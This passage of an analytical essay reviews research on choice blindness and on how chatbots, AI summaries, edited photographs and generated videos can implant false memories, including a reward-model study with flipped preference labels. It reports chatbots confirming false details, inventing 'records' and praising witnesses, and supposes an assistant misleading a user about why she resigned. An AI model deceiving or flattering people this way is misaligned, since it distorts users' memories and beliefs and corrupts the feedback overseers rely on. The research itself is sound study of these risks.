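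Giving reasons might also shift attitudes by persuading the speaker. Someone who looks for arguments against a tax may find some convincing, whatever she believes about her earlier answer. If this were the main cause, people who argued for longer should probably have shifted further. In the second experiment, people spoke for between 36 and 255 seconds, and among accepted answers the researchers found no relationship between speaking time and the size of the shift. Strandberg suggests that committing to a position aloud may matter more than the number of arguments given for it. Speaking time is a crude measure, though, because a short answer can contain a more convincing argument than a long one.

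Another possibility is that people wanted to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter. Strandberg and colleagues recognise this and propose varying how much social commitment the situation involves. Strandberg is more sceptical of cognitive dissonance, since participants showed little sign of discomfort in hundreds of interviews. But the experiments did not measure discomfort directly, and participants could easily have felt a mild conflict without mentioning it.

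Selection may also have biased the measured effect of giving reasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to explain their answers, but explaining made them more likely to correct the alterations. In the first experiment, people who gave reasons corrected 53.3% of altered answers, while the others corrected 43.6%. The alterations left uncorrected after an explanation may have been on the issues people cared about least, where their attitudes were easiest to shift.

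Counting all altered answers avoids this problem. On that measure, giving reasons added 3.0 mm to the immediate shift in the first experiment and 3.4 mm in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. A large effect on accepted answers could still produce such a small average. In the first experiment, people who only confirmed their answers accepted 56.4% of the alterations, and their accepted answers shifted by 16.7 mm more than corrected ones. For people who gave reasons, the figures were 46.7% and 26.3 mm:

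0.564 × 16.7 ≈ 9.4 mm

0.467 × 26.3 ≈ 12.3 mm

The difference is 2.9 mm. Confabulation may well strengthen a false answer once someone has accepted it, but the experiments provide weaker evidence for this than for the false answers' effect on attitudes. A system that asked users to justify a false answer would also give them more opportunity to notice the falsification.

### Whether people believed the false answers

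People can leave an altered answer uncorrected without believing it was theirs. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong photograph on eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps. When the researchers then revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, participants correctly identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly objected to. Their pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, at swapped photographs whether or not they objected. Many said they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

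In a second experiment with 23 people and photographs of unfamiliar faces, participants identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass, although their pupils again widened. Few people objected in the original study, perhaps partly because faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues argue that later changes in preference could come from people changing their minds and gradually forgetting what they had chosen. If they are right, some supposed cases of choice blindness don't involve a false belief about one's past.

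Strandberg's evidence gives some reason to think that people believed the answers on the tablet were their own. In the later experiment, almost nobody who corrected an altered answer suspected that the program had changed it. People who made corrections usually said they had made a mistake or changed their mind, so they accepted that they had made the mark. But someone who thinks she marked the wrong place by accident has no reason to conclude from the mark that she opposes a tax. She would also have to believe that it expressed what she thought at the time.

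People can also partly believe a false answer. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered answers in an online survey that about 3,100 people completed before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants left 55% of the alterations uncorrected. Their average confidence in those answers was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength, so some of them seem to have had doubts they did not act on.

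Some of the immediate shift in the Swedish experiments may therefore have come from people who knowingly went along with the tablet. This explains the shift a week later less convincingly, because anyone who still remembered and held their original view could have marked it on the paper survey. Participants might instead have changed their minds when they saw the altered answer. To distinguish this from a false belief about the past, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they remembered originally answering.

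### Swapped choices in the training of AI systems

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone misreported their choices.

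Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better answer in each pair. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading saying that the participant had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice in writing. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It did not show the other answer or label either one, so participants had to rely on their memory of the text.

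The 50 participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them missed all four of their own. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That participant was not typical. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% described the answer the person had originally chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". People who described their original choice may have remembered it well and barely read the new page. Some awareness of the swaps showed in 40% of participants. Several of them described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end but had never objected to one. The 91% of swaps that nobody pointed out therefore can't all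 be cases in which people came to believe they had preferred the other answer.

The swap also came after the participant had chosen, so it would not have changed the label that a developer normally uses for training. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a large public set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another. With 10% wrong labels, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

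These results show that raters often don't challenge a false report of their choice, and that developers may not notice wrong labels, but they don't show that the first problem causes the second. It could if a company misreported raters' earlier choices when asking them to confirm or revise those choices, then trained on their replies. A chatbot that misreported what a user had liked and then learned from the user's next judgements could create a similar loop. Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but bases this on earlier studies and did not measure the raters' preferences again.

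### Whether shifted ratings are shifted values

The tablet experiments measured attitudes towards particular policies, not the values behind them. The woman who argued against taxing the rich appealed to generosity and the value of rewarding hard work. She could have held both values all along and originally supported the tax because she also cared about equality. The false answer may only have changed which of her values she thought of first.

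Voting intentions offer a broader test because they depend on many attitudes and loyalties. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on the main issues of a Swedish election so that their total score favoured the coalition they opposed. Participants noticed no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% endorsed the false score. When the researchers asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched coalition and 19% had gone from clearly supporting one to being undecided.

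Rieznik and colleagues did not find that altered answers changed voting intentions in Argentina. They questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires face to face, and none of those who had intended to vote for either candidate changed their mind, even though most had accepted at least one altered answer. Some spoke of strong feelings against the other party, and others said that the survey had missed what they cared about. In the online version, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers were left alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Voters were better at noticing alterations on their own side's central issues, such as corruption for opposition voters and social programmes for government supporters.

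*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found a similar limit during the contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Researchers altered people's ratings of the two candidates' leadership qualities to make the ratings look more moderate. Most participants then explained why they were so open-minded, and one Trump supporter said he liked to think of himself as "a little moderate". Yet their overall ratings did not differ from a comparison group's. People can accept a false description of several of their opinions, and even of their character, without changing the overall judgement those opinions supposedly support.

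The moral survey came closest to testing values, since some of its statements were about general principles, such as whether it can be justifiable to harm another person. It showed that people will sometimes defend the opposite of a principle they endorsed minutes earlier, but it did not show that they later act on the new one. Strandberg and colleagues suggest testing whether people become more altruistic, fair or patriotic after accepting and defending a false report of their values. In a convincing version of that experiment, researchers would wait at least a week and then ask participants to make decisions that nobody had discussed with them, such as how much of their payment to give away.

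## Chatbots and AI summaries that distort what people remember seeing or reading

The false food profiles and altered survey answers came from researchers or from programs that followed the researchers' script. A generative chatbot composes each reply during the conversation, so it can respond to a person's doubts and mistakes. AI systems also summarise videos, articles and meetings, and people may read an inaccurate summary after their own memory of the original has begun to fade. Researchers have tested both chatbot replies and summaries using videos and articles, which let them check every answer against the original.

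### A chatbot that questioned witnesses

Chan and colleagues ran the first such experiment with a chatbot based on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They showed 200 people two and a half minutes of silent security footage of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short break to play Pac-Man, the participants were randomly divided into four groups of 50. One group wasn't questioned. A second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions about the video. A third answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script and didn't react to their answers. The fourth had a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to comment on their answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

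Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to confirm answers that matched either the truth or the false detail, using phrases such as "in line with the evidence".

After another short break, all 200 people answered new questions about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions were about the false details, for example "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" The researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 people answered the same questions. The table shows the average number of false memories out of five.

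| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

On the day of the video, people questioned by the generative chatbot had over three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. The 36.4% is a share of answers, not of people, because it is 1.82 divided by five.

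Each group's treatment added something to the one before, so the differences between groups give a rough idea of what each addition did. Misleading questions alone raised the rate by 10.8 percentage points. Putting the same questions in a chat window added 5.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The generative chatbot's comments on people's answers added another 9.6 points, about as much as the misleading questions themselves.

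A week later, the false memories induced by the generative chatbot had not faded, but false memories had become more common in the other groups. The rate nearly doubled among people who had received no questioning, and the gap between the generative chatbot and the survey fell from 14.8 points to 7.6. Only the difference between the generative chatbot and no questioning was still statistically significant. Chan and colleagues attribute the rise in the other groups to source-monitoring errors. The test may also have contributed, because a week earlier everyone had read a question about the robbers arriving by car.

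Chan and colleagues also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after talking to the generative chatbot as after no questioning (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3). This measure is hard to interpret because of how they calculated it. They subtracted 4 from each answer they had counted as a false memory, so anyone who had a false memory should have scored at least 1. An average of 0.475 must therefore include zeros for people with no false memories. Part of the difference in "confidence" is there because more people in the chatbot group had a false memory at all.

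### How the conversation changed people's answers

In one conversation, a participant answered "yes" to a question about the security camera. The question falsely presupposed that there was a car, and either answer would have left the car in the story. To reject the car, she would have had to correct a question that was about the camera.

The chatbot then told her that her answer was correct. She believed it was a police system, so she might reasonably have assumed it had access to evidence she hadn't seen. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human interviewers in which confirming witnesses' invented answers made false memories more common.

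The chatbot also repeated the whole claim as fact, including where the robbers had dropped off the car. By then she had seen the car mentioned twice in a few seconds, once in a question and once in a statement. Chan and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people have more trouble identifying the source of a suggestion if they have encountered it several times in varied contexts.

The chatbot then elaborated, speculating that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces. That gave the participant a reason to picture a car outside the shop, and people partly use such visual detail to judge whether they really saw something. Finally, the chatbot praised her attention to detail as "commendable" and said it would help the investigation. Praise may make people less willing to reconsider an answer, especially if they think the police are relying on it.

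The experiment can't show how much each of these steps contributed, because the generative chatbot used them together. However, the program chose at random whether to ask GPT-4 for extra detail, and asked about 80% of the time. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check whether people were more likely to accept the false details after the longer replies.

Chan and colleagues partly blame sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This fits the conversation about the camera, but not another in which the chatbot asked about a robber with a tattoo. The participant wasn't sure there had been one, and none of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", but that the tattoo was easy to miss and few people had noticed it. The participant later reported having seen it. The supposed records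 gave the participant a reason to change their answer, and being told that the tattoo was easy to miss made changing it less embarrassing. However, one conversation can't show that the reply caused the false report, since 10.8% of answers were wrong even among people whom nobody had questioned.

### Talking about an article and reading a summary of it

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested whether false information distorts memory more in a conversation than in a written summary. They gave 180 people an article to read and randomly divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further with the article, one read an honest summary of it, one read a misleading summary, one discussed it with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot.

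The articles concerned an election in Thailand, the development of medicines, or shoplifting in Britain. According to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language account, *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию*, each group had 36 people, and the misleading versions mixed false information with accurate facts. Participants then answered 15 questions about what was in the original article, ten on true points and five on false ones. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and rated their confidence.

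People who talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. Those who read the misleading summary reported slightly more false memories than people in the control and honest groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. The MIT Media Lab, where the team works, reports that the misleading chatbot led to significantly more false recollections than misleading text did.

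The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their true memories than people in the honest groups were. Chan and colleagues had found no such loss of confidence after the robbery interviews. The reason for the difference is unclear, but some readers may have noticed that the chatbot's version conflicted with their memory and begun to doubt both. If so, a chatbot could weaken someone's trust in their memory without persuading them of any particular claim.

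In *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, a column on the MIT Media Lab's website, Pataranutaporn points out that a deceiver who can alter memories doesn't need to forge a newspaper's website. The deceiver only has to convince people that they once read something there, and people seldom question their own memories.

### Summaries with the wrong road sign

The weak result for summaries came from groups of 36, which are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) used a much larger sample and found a strong effect in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, a paper they prepared for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They first counted the errors that AI systems made when summarising a video, then tested how one false detail affected people who had watched it.

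For the first part, they used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up again. The clips were nearly identical, but one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, to summarise each clip five times. Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 errors. On average they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two short clips and one prompt are a narrow basis for estimating how often AI systems make mistakes in general, and newer models may do much better.

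For the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary. The researchers analysed 328 people's answers. ChatGPT wrote the summaries, and the researchers edited them so that about half of the participants read about the sign they had seen and the rest read about the other sign. Participants then took a memory test with two possible answers to each question. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the researchers asked them to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary.

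Most participants who had read an accurate summary (83.6%) chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. The misleading summary had much the same effect as the misleading question in Loftus's classic experiment with the same two signs. Participants hadn't forgotten the whole scene, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or by night.

Some features of the experiment favoured the misinformation effect. The researchers gave people the summary shortly before the test, and Loftus and her colleagues had found that false information has more influence then than straight after the event. Participants also read the summary one sentence at a time, with at least a second on each page, according to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*. People who skim a summary at work might never take in the false detail, but they would also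 be less likely to notice that it was wrong.

The experiment shows that a plausible false detail can change people's answers, and AI systems make many mistakes without being asked to, but how often these ordinary mistakes distort memory is still unknown. The most striking error in the AI summaries was an omission, while the experiment tested summaries that replaced one detail with another. It doesn't show whether reading a summary that leaves out the collision makes people forget the collision. Gemini often got important details wrong, but such errors appeared in only 30% of the summaries by ChatGPT, the system whose text participants read.

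Sim and colleagues also told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that, among people who had read the misleading version, 46.3% of those told it was by AI and 43.4% of those told it was by a transcriber chose the right sign. The difference was not statistically significant. Trust in AI and familiarity with it made no clear difference either. Chan and colleagues had found that people with more experience of AI technology, but less of chatbots, formed more false memories. But they tested 17 characteristics at once in 200 people, so that result may well be due to chance.

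### Changed memories and borrowed answers

People can give the answer in a summary without their memory having changed. Someone who never noticed the road sign may rely on the summary, while someone who remembers a stop sign may decide that the written account is probably more reliable. Only a person who now remembers seeing the yield sign described in the summary has a false memory in the strict sense. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking a question with two possible answers.

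A simple calculation shows how many people the summary may have influenced. Suppose that some readers always give the answer in the summary, that the rest ignore it and rely on the video, and that both groups in the experiment contained the same proportion of each. The readers who follow the summary are all correct when it is accurate and all wrong when it is misleading, so their share is the difference between the two groups:

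83.6% − 44.8% = 38.8%

The other 61.2% must have supplied all the correct answers in the misled group. Their accuracy would then be:

44.8 ÷ 61.2 ≈ 73%

On these assumptions, about two in five people followed the summary. TecnoAndroid reports that more than half of the misled readers had an implanted false memory, but that figure counts everyone who chose the wrong sign, including people who would have got it wrong anyway. Even the two in five include people who took their answer from the summary without actually remembering the wrong sign.

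Borrowing an AI's false answers can greatly reduce people's accuracy, even if their memories don't change. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller and Pierri, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 900 people answered questions about videos they could watch while answering. Some also had an AI assistant that the researchers had designed to give false answers, and their accuracy fell by up to 32%. Poor memory is unlikely to explain the drop, because these participants could have checked the video but relied on the assistant instead.

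Two points suggest that the road sign result involves more than this. Sim and colleagues told people to answer from the video, which should have discouraged anyone who clearly remembered the sign from deferring to the summary. If people had been deciding which source to believe, the label on the summary might also have mattered, unless they considered AI systems and human transcribers equally reliable. Neither point applies to people who didn't remember the sign, since they could have sincerely followed the instruction and still had only the summary to go on.

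In the robbery experiment, people reported as many false details a week after talking to the chatbot as they had before, even though they no longer had its answers in front of them. But they had already answered the same questions once, and some may have repeated their earlier answers. The experiment with articles allowed people to answer "unsure", so those who had forgotten a point didn't have to guess.

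Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by leaving the false answer out of the test. A person who saw a stop sign and read about a yield sign would choose between a stop sign and, say, a no-entry sign. If misled people chose the stop sign as often as people who had read nothing about road signs, the original memory would probably still be there. Researchers could also ask whether participants could picture the yield sign or only believed it had been there.

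The food experiments suggest that a false belief about the past may affect someone's tastes even if they do not remember the event. Someone who believes an AI system's account of what happened could therefore be affected too, if they still believe it later. A person who only gives the answer that seems expected does not hold the belief, so they should not be affected in this way.

### From a stranger's robbery to one's own life

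None of these experiments tested an important belief about a participant's own past. A participant who remembers that robbers arrived by car has a belief about her own experience in a limited sense, because she thinks she saw it. But she learns nothing about her character from it, and it gives her no reason to like or dislike anything. The researchers also did not measure whether participants' values changed. In each experiment, they either instructed the AI system to mislead people or edited its text themselves.

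Research on police reports comes slightly closer to testing people's judgements. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers write that errors in such a report can distort both people's memory of an incident and their perceptions of it, though safeguards gave partial protection. These perceptions are still judgements about other people, and a reader could change them without changing her standards for judging violence.

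An assistant could easily ask a misleading question about a user's life. Suppose a woman left a job because the commute was too long, and an assistant later asks whether her family supported her when she resigned on principle. She might answer the question about her family without correcting the reason for her resignation. If she says they did, the assistant could agree, praise her courage and describe how difficult the decision must have been.

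She has much better evidence about her own resignation than the participants had about a short video, and she may correct the assistant. It would probably be easier to mislead her about why she resigned than about whether she did. People often have several reasons for a decision and may not remember years later how much each one mattered, and there is no recording to check. In the choice blindness experiments, people sometimes explained and defended answers they had never given. A false motive for a real event might be easier to accept than an invented event, and it would bear more directly on what she thinks she values.

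## Edited photographs and generated videos of oneself

With image generators, artificial agents can show people a past that never happened as well as describe it. Psychologists began testing how such images affect memory with doctored childhood photographs, when making one took some skill. Wade, Garry and Read (2002), in *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, studied 20 students in New Zealand. The students' relatives confirmed that they had never been up in a hot air balloon and supplied photographs of them aged four to eight. The researchers used Photoshop to paste each child and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon ride.

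Over one to two weeks, an interviewer met each student three times to discuss this picture and three genuine ones. Students who remembered nothing about an event closed their eyes and imagined being back in the scene, and spent a few minutes each night trying to recall it. Nobody remembered the balloon ride on first seeing the picture. Seven students had reported at least some details by the end of the first interview, and ten had by the end of the third. The coders judged that four of the ten had a clear memory and six a partial one.

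One of the four students at first had "no memory whatsoever" of the ride. By the third interview, this student recalled paying about $10 to go up some 20 metres near a local school, and was fairly sure that their mother had stayed on the ground to take the photograph. The student probably inferred this last detail from the photograph, since it explains how the picture was taken. Less than 30% of what students reported about the ride was visible in the picture. They seem to have treated it mainly as proof, and several said that the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it.

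### Pictures compared with words

All 20 students saw the doctored picture and most did the imagination exercises, so the experiment couldn't show how much the picture contributed. Brewin and Andrews list a later experiment in which some people saw a doctored balloon photograph and others read a false story about the ride. Of those who read the story, 82% reported some recollection, compared with 50% of those who saw the photograph. One explanation is that readers have to picture the scene themselves and so process it more deeply.

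Fake videos have not proved clearly better than words at creating false memories either. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos that typically put one person's face on another's body. Only two tested memory, and both found that deepfakes could produce false memories, but no more often than text did. These two studies concerned films and other entertainment, so they do not show whether a video of oneself would be more convincing.

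A real photograph can support a false story. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, researchers asked 45 students to remember a prank from their school days that had never happened. According to Brewin and Andrews, the prank was putting slime in a teacher's desk. About half the students were given a genuine class photograph from the time, which showed only that they had been in the class. By one of the stricter counts, 65% of those with the photograph formed a false memory, compared with 23% of the others.

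*Why do doctored images distort memory?* (2009) offers two explanations for the effect of fake images: they make the event feel familiar, and they make the accompanying claim more credible. A genuine photograph could plausibly do both. An assistant with access to someone's photo library could therefore attach a false story to a real picture instead of generating a fake one.

In one virtual reality experiment with 55 children, some watched a digital double of themselves do something they had never done, such as swimming with whales. Others watched another child's double, imagined the event, or did none of these, as a control group. Among the older children, both those who watched their own double and those who only imagined the event formed more false memories than the control group. Preschool children formed false memories about equally often in all four groups. With about 14 children in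 each group, the experiment was too small to show whether seeing oneself matters more than seeing someone else.

### Edited photographs and their animated versions

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that used commercial AI tools and pictures of other people and places. In it, 200 people in the United States had two minutes to look through 24 photographs of everyday scenes, news events and documentary subjects. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before looking through a second set.

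The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four versions of this second set. One group saw the original photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the 24. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, one group's based on the originals and the other's on the edited set. The edits changed people, objects or settings. One altered a woman's expression, another added a military vehicle, and a third removed signs of melting ice.

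The researchers told participants that they would see some images, then "filtered" versions, and then give feedback on the filter. The second set was labelled as enhanced by AI in every group, even the one that saw the originals twice. Nobody learned what the edits had changed. Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, with the important detail masked, by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table shows the results for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

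| Second set | False memories | Correct answers | Confidence in false memories (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.54 |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.03 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.41 |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Most of the increase came from the editing, which added 12.5 percentage points when people saw photographs and 15 when they saw videos. Turning the photographs into videos added 4.8 points for the originals and 7.3 for the edited ones, and either difference could be due to chance.

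The confidence result is less certain. Scores varied almost twice as much in the control group as among people who saw edited photographs. As in the robbery experiment, the averages may include zeros for people with no false memories, which would lower the control group's average the most.

All three kinds of edit increased false memories. For changes to people, the rate was 19.0% in the control group and 45.3% in the group that saw videos of edited photographs. The rates were 15.6% and 36.7% for changes to objects, and 9.5% and 33.3% for changes to settings. Familiarity with AI filters and scepticism towards official information made no clear difference. Older people had slightly fewer false memories, roughly one fewer for every 30 years of age.

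Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that a label may not be enough to protect people. But every group saw the same label, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect. The word "enhanced" also suggests brighter colours or a sharper image, so someone who reads it has little reason to suspect that the bride's smile was added. A label that described the change might work better.

The participants had also seen each original for only a few seconds, minutes before they saw another version of it. Someone who remembers the military vehicle but not which set it was in has made a fairly small source-monitoring error. People remember their own weddings better than pictures they saw briefly, but they may also trust their own photographs more and look at them for years.

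### Videos of things users never did

The app Sora, which OpenAI closed after about six months, let people put themselves into AI-generated videos. Users recorded their face, said a few numbers, and could then describe a scene for their double to appear in. Requarth reports that his friend Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years, made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, Deutsch briefly felt as if he had made the climb. He said it felt "like a memory, very faintly".

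Another user, the producer Elena Piech, said she could sense the layout of an imaginary city around her double, as she could with places she had visited but not with the set of the sitcom *Friends*. Deutsch also made a video of the two of them riding jet skis on New York's East River, which left Piech with a slight feeling that they had really spent time together.

These are anecdotes from two people who know each other. Nobody tested their memories or scanned their brains, so Requarth's suggestions about which brain regions were involved are speculative. Both described a hint of recollection, but neither believed that the events had happened. If belief is what changes preferences, as the food experiments suggest, Deutsch's experience should have little effect on what he wants unless he starts to believe he made the climb.

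### Plausibility, repetition and forgetting the source

Elizabeth Loftus told Requarth that people would easily reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison, because they know they have never been there. Experiments with false stories support her claim. In one small study that Brewin and Andrews reviewed, 15% of participants formed a memory of getting lost in a mall, but none formed a memory of having an enema. In another, 22% formed a memory of a religious event that was plausible for them, while 6% formed a memory of an implausible one.

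Brewin and Andrews also cite evidence that plausibility strongly predicts whether people believe an event happened, but only weakly predicts whether they seem to recollect it. This could explain how Deutsch briefly seemed to remember something he knew he hadn't done. It also suggests that ordinary scenes are more likely to mislead people than spectacular ones. Videos set in her own apartment unsettled Piech most. Sora had apparently reconstructed the room from the background of her first recording, and she said the result was about 65% right.

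Repeated viewing should make a scene more familiar and easier to picture, and people treat both as signs that they experienced something. Loftus's family house burned down when she was in high school, and she has often looked at magazine photographs of it. She says she now has trouble remembering anything the photographs don't show. The fire was real, so her example shows that pictures can crowd out other memories, not that they can create a memory of something that never happened. Requarth adds that the experiments in which repetition strengthened false memories usually asked people to try to remember, whereas app users may only watch.

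Someone who makes a fake video of herself also knows that it is fake, at least at first. Ching and colleagues describe a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message for longer than they remember their reason for discounting it. A user could still picture the scene set in her living room after forgetting that she typed the description. The studies in their review would not have detected this because they all measured people's reactions immediately. Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009) found in *Digitally manipulating memory* that doctored videos of people's own actions distorted their beliefs and memories two weeks later, but those people presumably thought the videos were genuine.

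### From pictures to attitudes

Science 2.0's *Pictures may not lie but doctored photos change history* describes an experiment in which people who saw a doctored photograph of a protest in Rome recalled the protest as more violent, and people who saw doctored photographs said they were less inclined to join protests in future. The experiment concerned public events instead of the participants' own lives. A frightening picture could also put people off protests without changing what they remember.

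Nash and Wade (2009), in *Innocent but proven guilty*, came closer to testing a belief about one's own character. They falsely accused people of having cheated in a gambling task earlier that day. They told everyone that there was video evidence, and showed half of them a fake video. Some people confessed and came to believe that they had cheated. A person who believes this has reason to think she is less honest than she had supposed, but she won't necessarily value honesty less, and she might resolve to be more careful.

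Videos of themselves can also affect how people feel about their appearance. Requarth imagines a 17-year-old whose feed shows her double getting ready for school, looking slightly better than usual in a dress she can buy through the app. After months of such videos, he suggests, she might half-remember those mornings as real and feel that she looked worse than usual on every actual morning. By contrast, in an experiment that Ching and colleagues review, young women who saw their own faces on a celebrity's body felt more satisfied with their looks. But the researchers measured this straight after the video, before the women would have had time to forget where the image came from.

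### Editing one's own photographs

People also alter pictures of their past by choice. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, asked 12 people in Australia to use AI to edit three of their own photographs, taken about one, five and ten years earlier. For each photograph, the researchers asked questions such as whether the participant would change anything to match how they had felt or what they remembered.

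The participants often saw their edits as corrections. One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but it looked overcast in the photograph, so she added sunshine. Another asked the tool to tidy some birthday balloons. She preferred the result, even though it misspelled "Birthday", because it looked more like what she had seen when she first opened the door. Wu and colleagues say these participants were trying to match their "felt memory". The women may well have been right about the heat and the balloons. But a photograph is one of the few things that can show a person that her memory is wrong, and it can't do that once she has edited it to fit the memory.

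Participants were much more protective of faces than of settings. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that an edited photograph looked as real as the original, they rated edits to faces 2.80 on average and edits to settings 4.16. One participant said that seeing an altered face was like "looking at another person". This reaction may help people notice when a tool has changed someone they know, but it doesn't help them notice a changed background. In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, false memories about settings more than tripled.

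Choosing an edit also involves imagining it. Nash and colleagues found that imagining an action and seeing fake footage of it could each distort memory, and that doing both had at least the sum of their separate effects. Someone who describes the scene she wants and then looks at the result both imagines it and sees it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people may eventually forget having made their own edits, and they propose testing whether it matters who makes them.

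One participant in the Australian study had swapped hats with a friend on a trip. She used the tool to put her own hat back on her head in a photo, then worried that in a few years she would forget the swap. Eight of the 12 participants worried that edited photographs might change their memories, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

### Changes the user did not choose

If this woman forgets about the hats, it would be odd to say that the tool manipulated her, because she asked for the change, knew what it was, and had her own reason for wanting it. But she agreed only to that change. When she asked the tool to remove a crowd from another photograph, it also removed a pier, and for a moment she wasn't sure which of two places she was looking at. The tool gave other participants broad, white-toothed smiles that they did not recognise as their own. Wu and colleagues attribute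 these smiles to the large share of Western images in the training data.

The missing pier was probably a mistake, though it could still leave her with a false belief about where she had been. The case for calling an alteration manipulation is much stronger if a company chooses it for its effect on what users believe or buy, and relies on them to overlook it or forget that it was generated. The dress in Requarth's example would qualify if the company expected the girl to confuse the videos with her own mornings.

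A system could also become more flattering without anyone planning it. Requarth argues that users keep videos in which they look confident and regenerate the awkward ones, so a system that learns from their choices will tend to flatter them more over time. This would not count as manipulation on an account that requires intent, but it could on one that considers only how the influence works, because users would be forming beliefs about themselves from images selected to please them.

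Wu and colleagues propose that editing tools keep the original photograph, show a history of the changes, store a record of them in exported files, and ask for confirmation before adding or removing people in old pictures. These measures would help users who forget an edit or miss a mistake. They would protect users less from a company that profits from the alterations, because that company would usually design the history and decide which changes it includes.

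## A chatbot that told a user about her past lives

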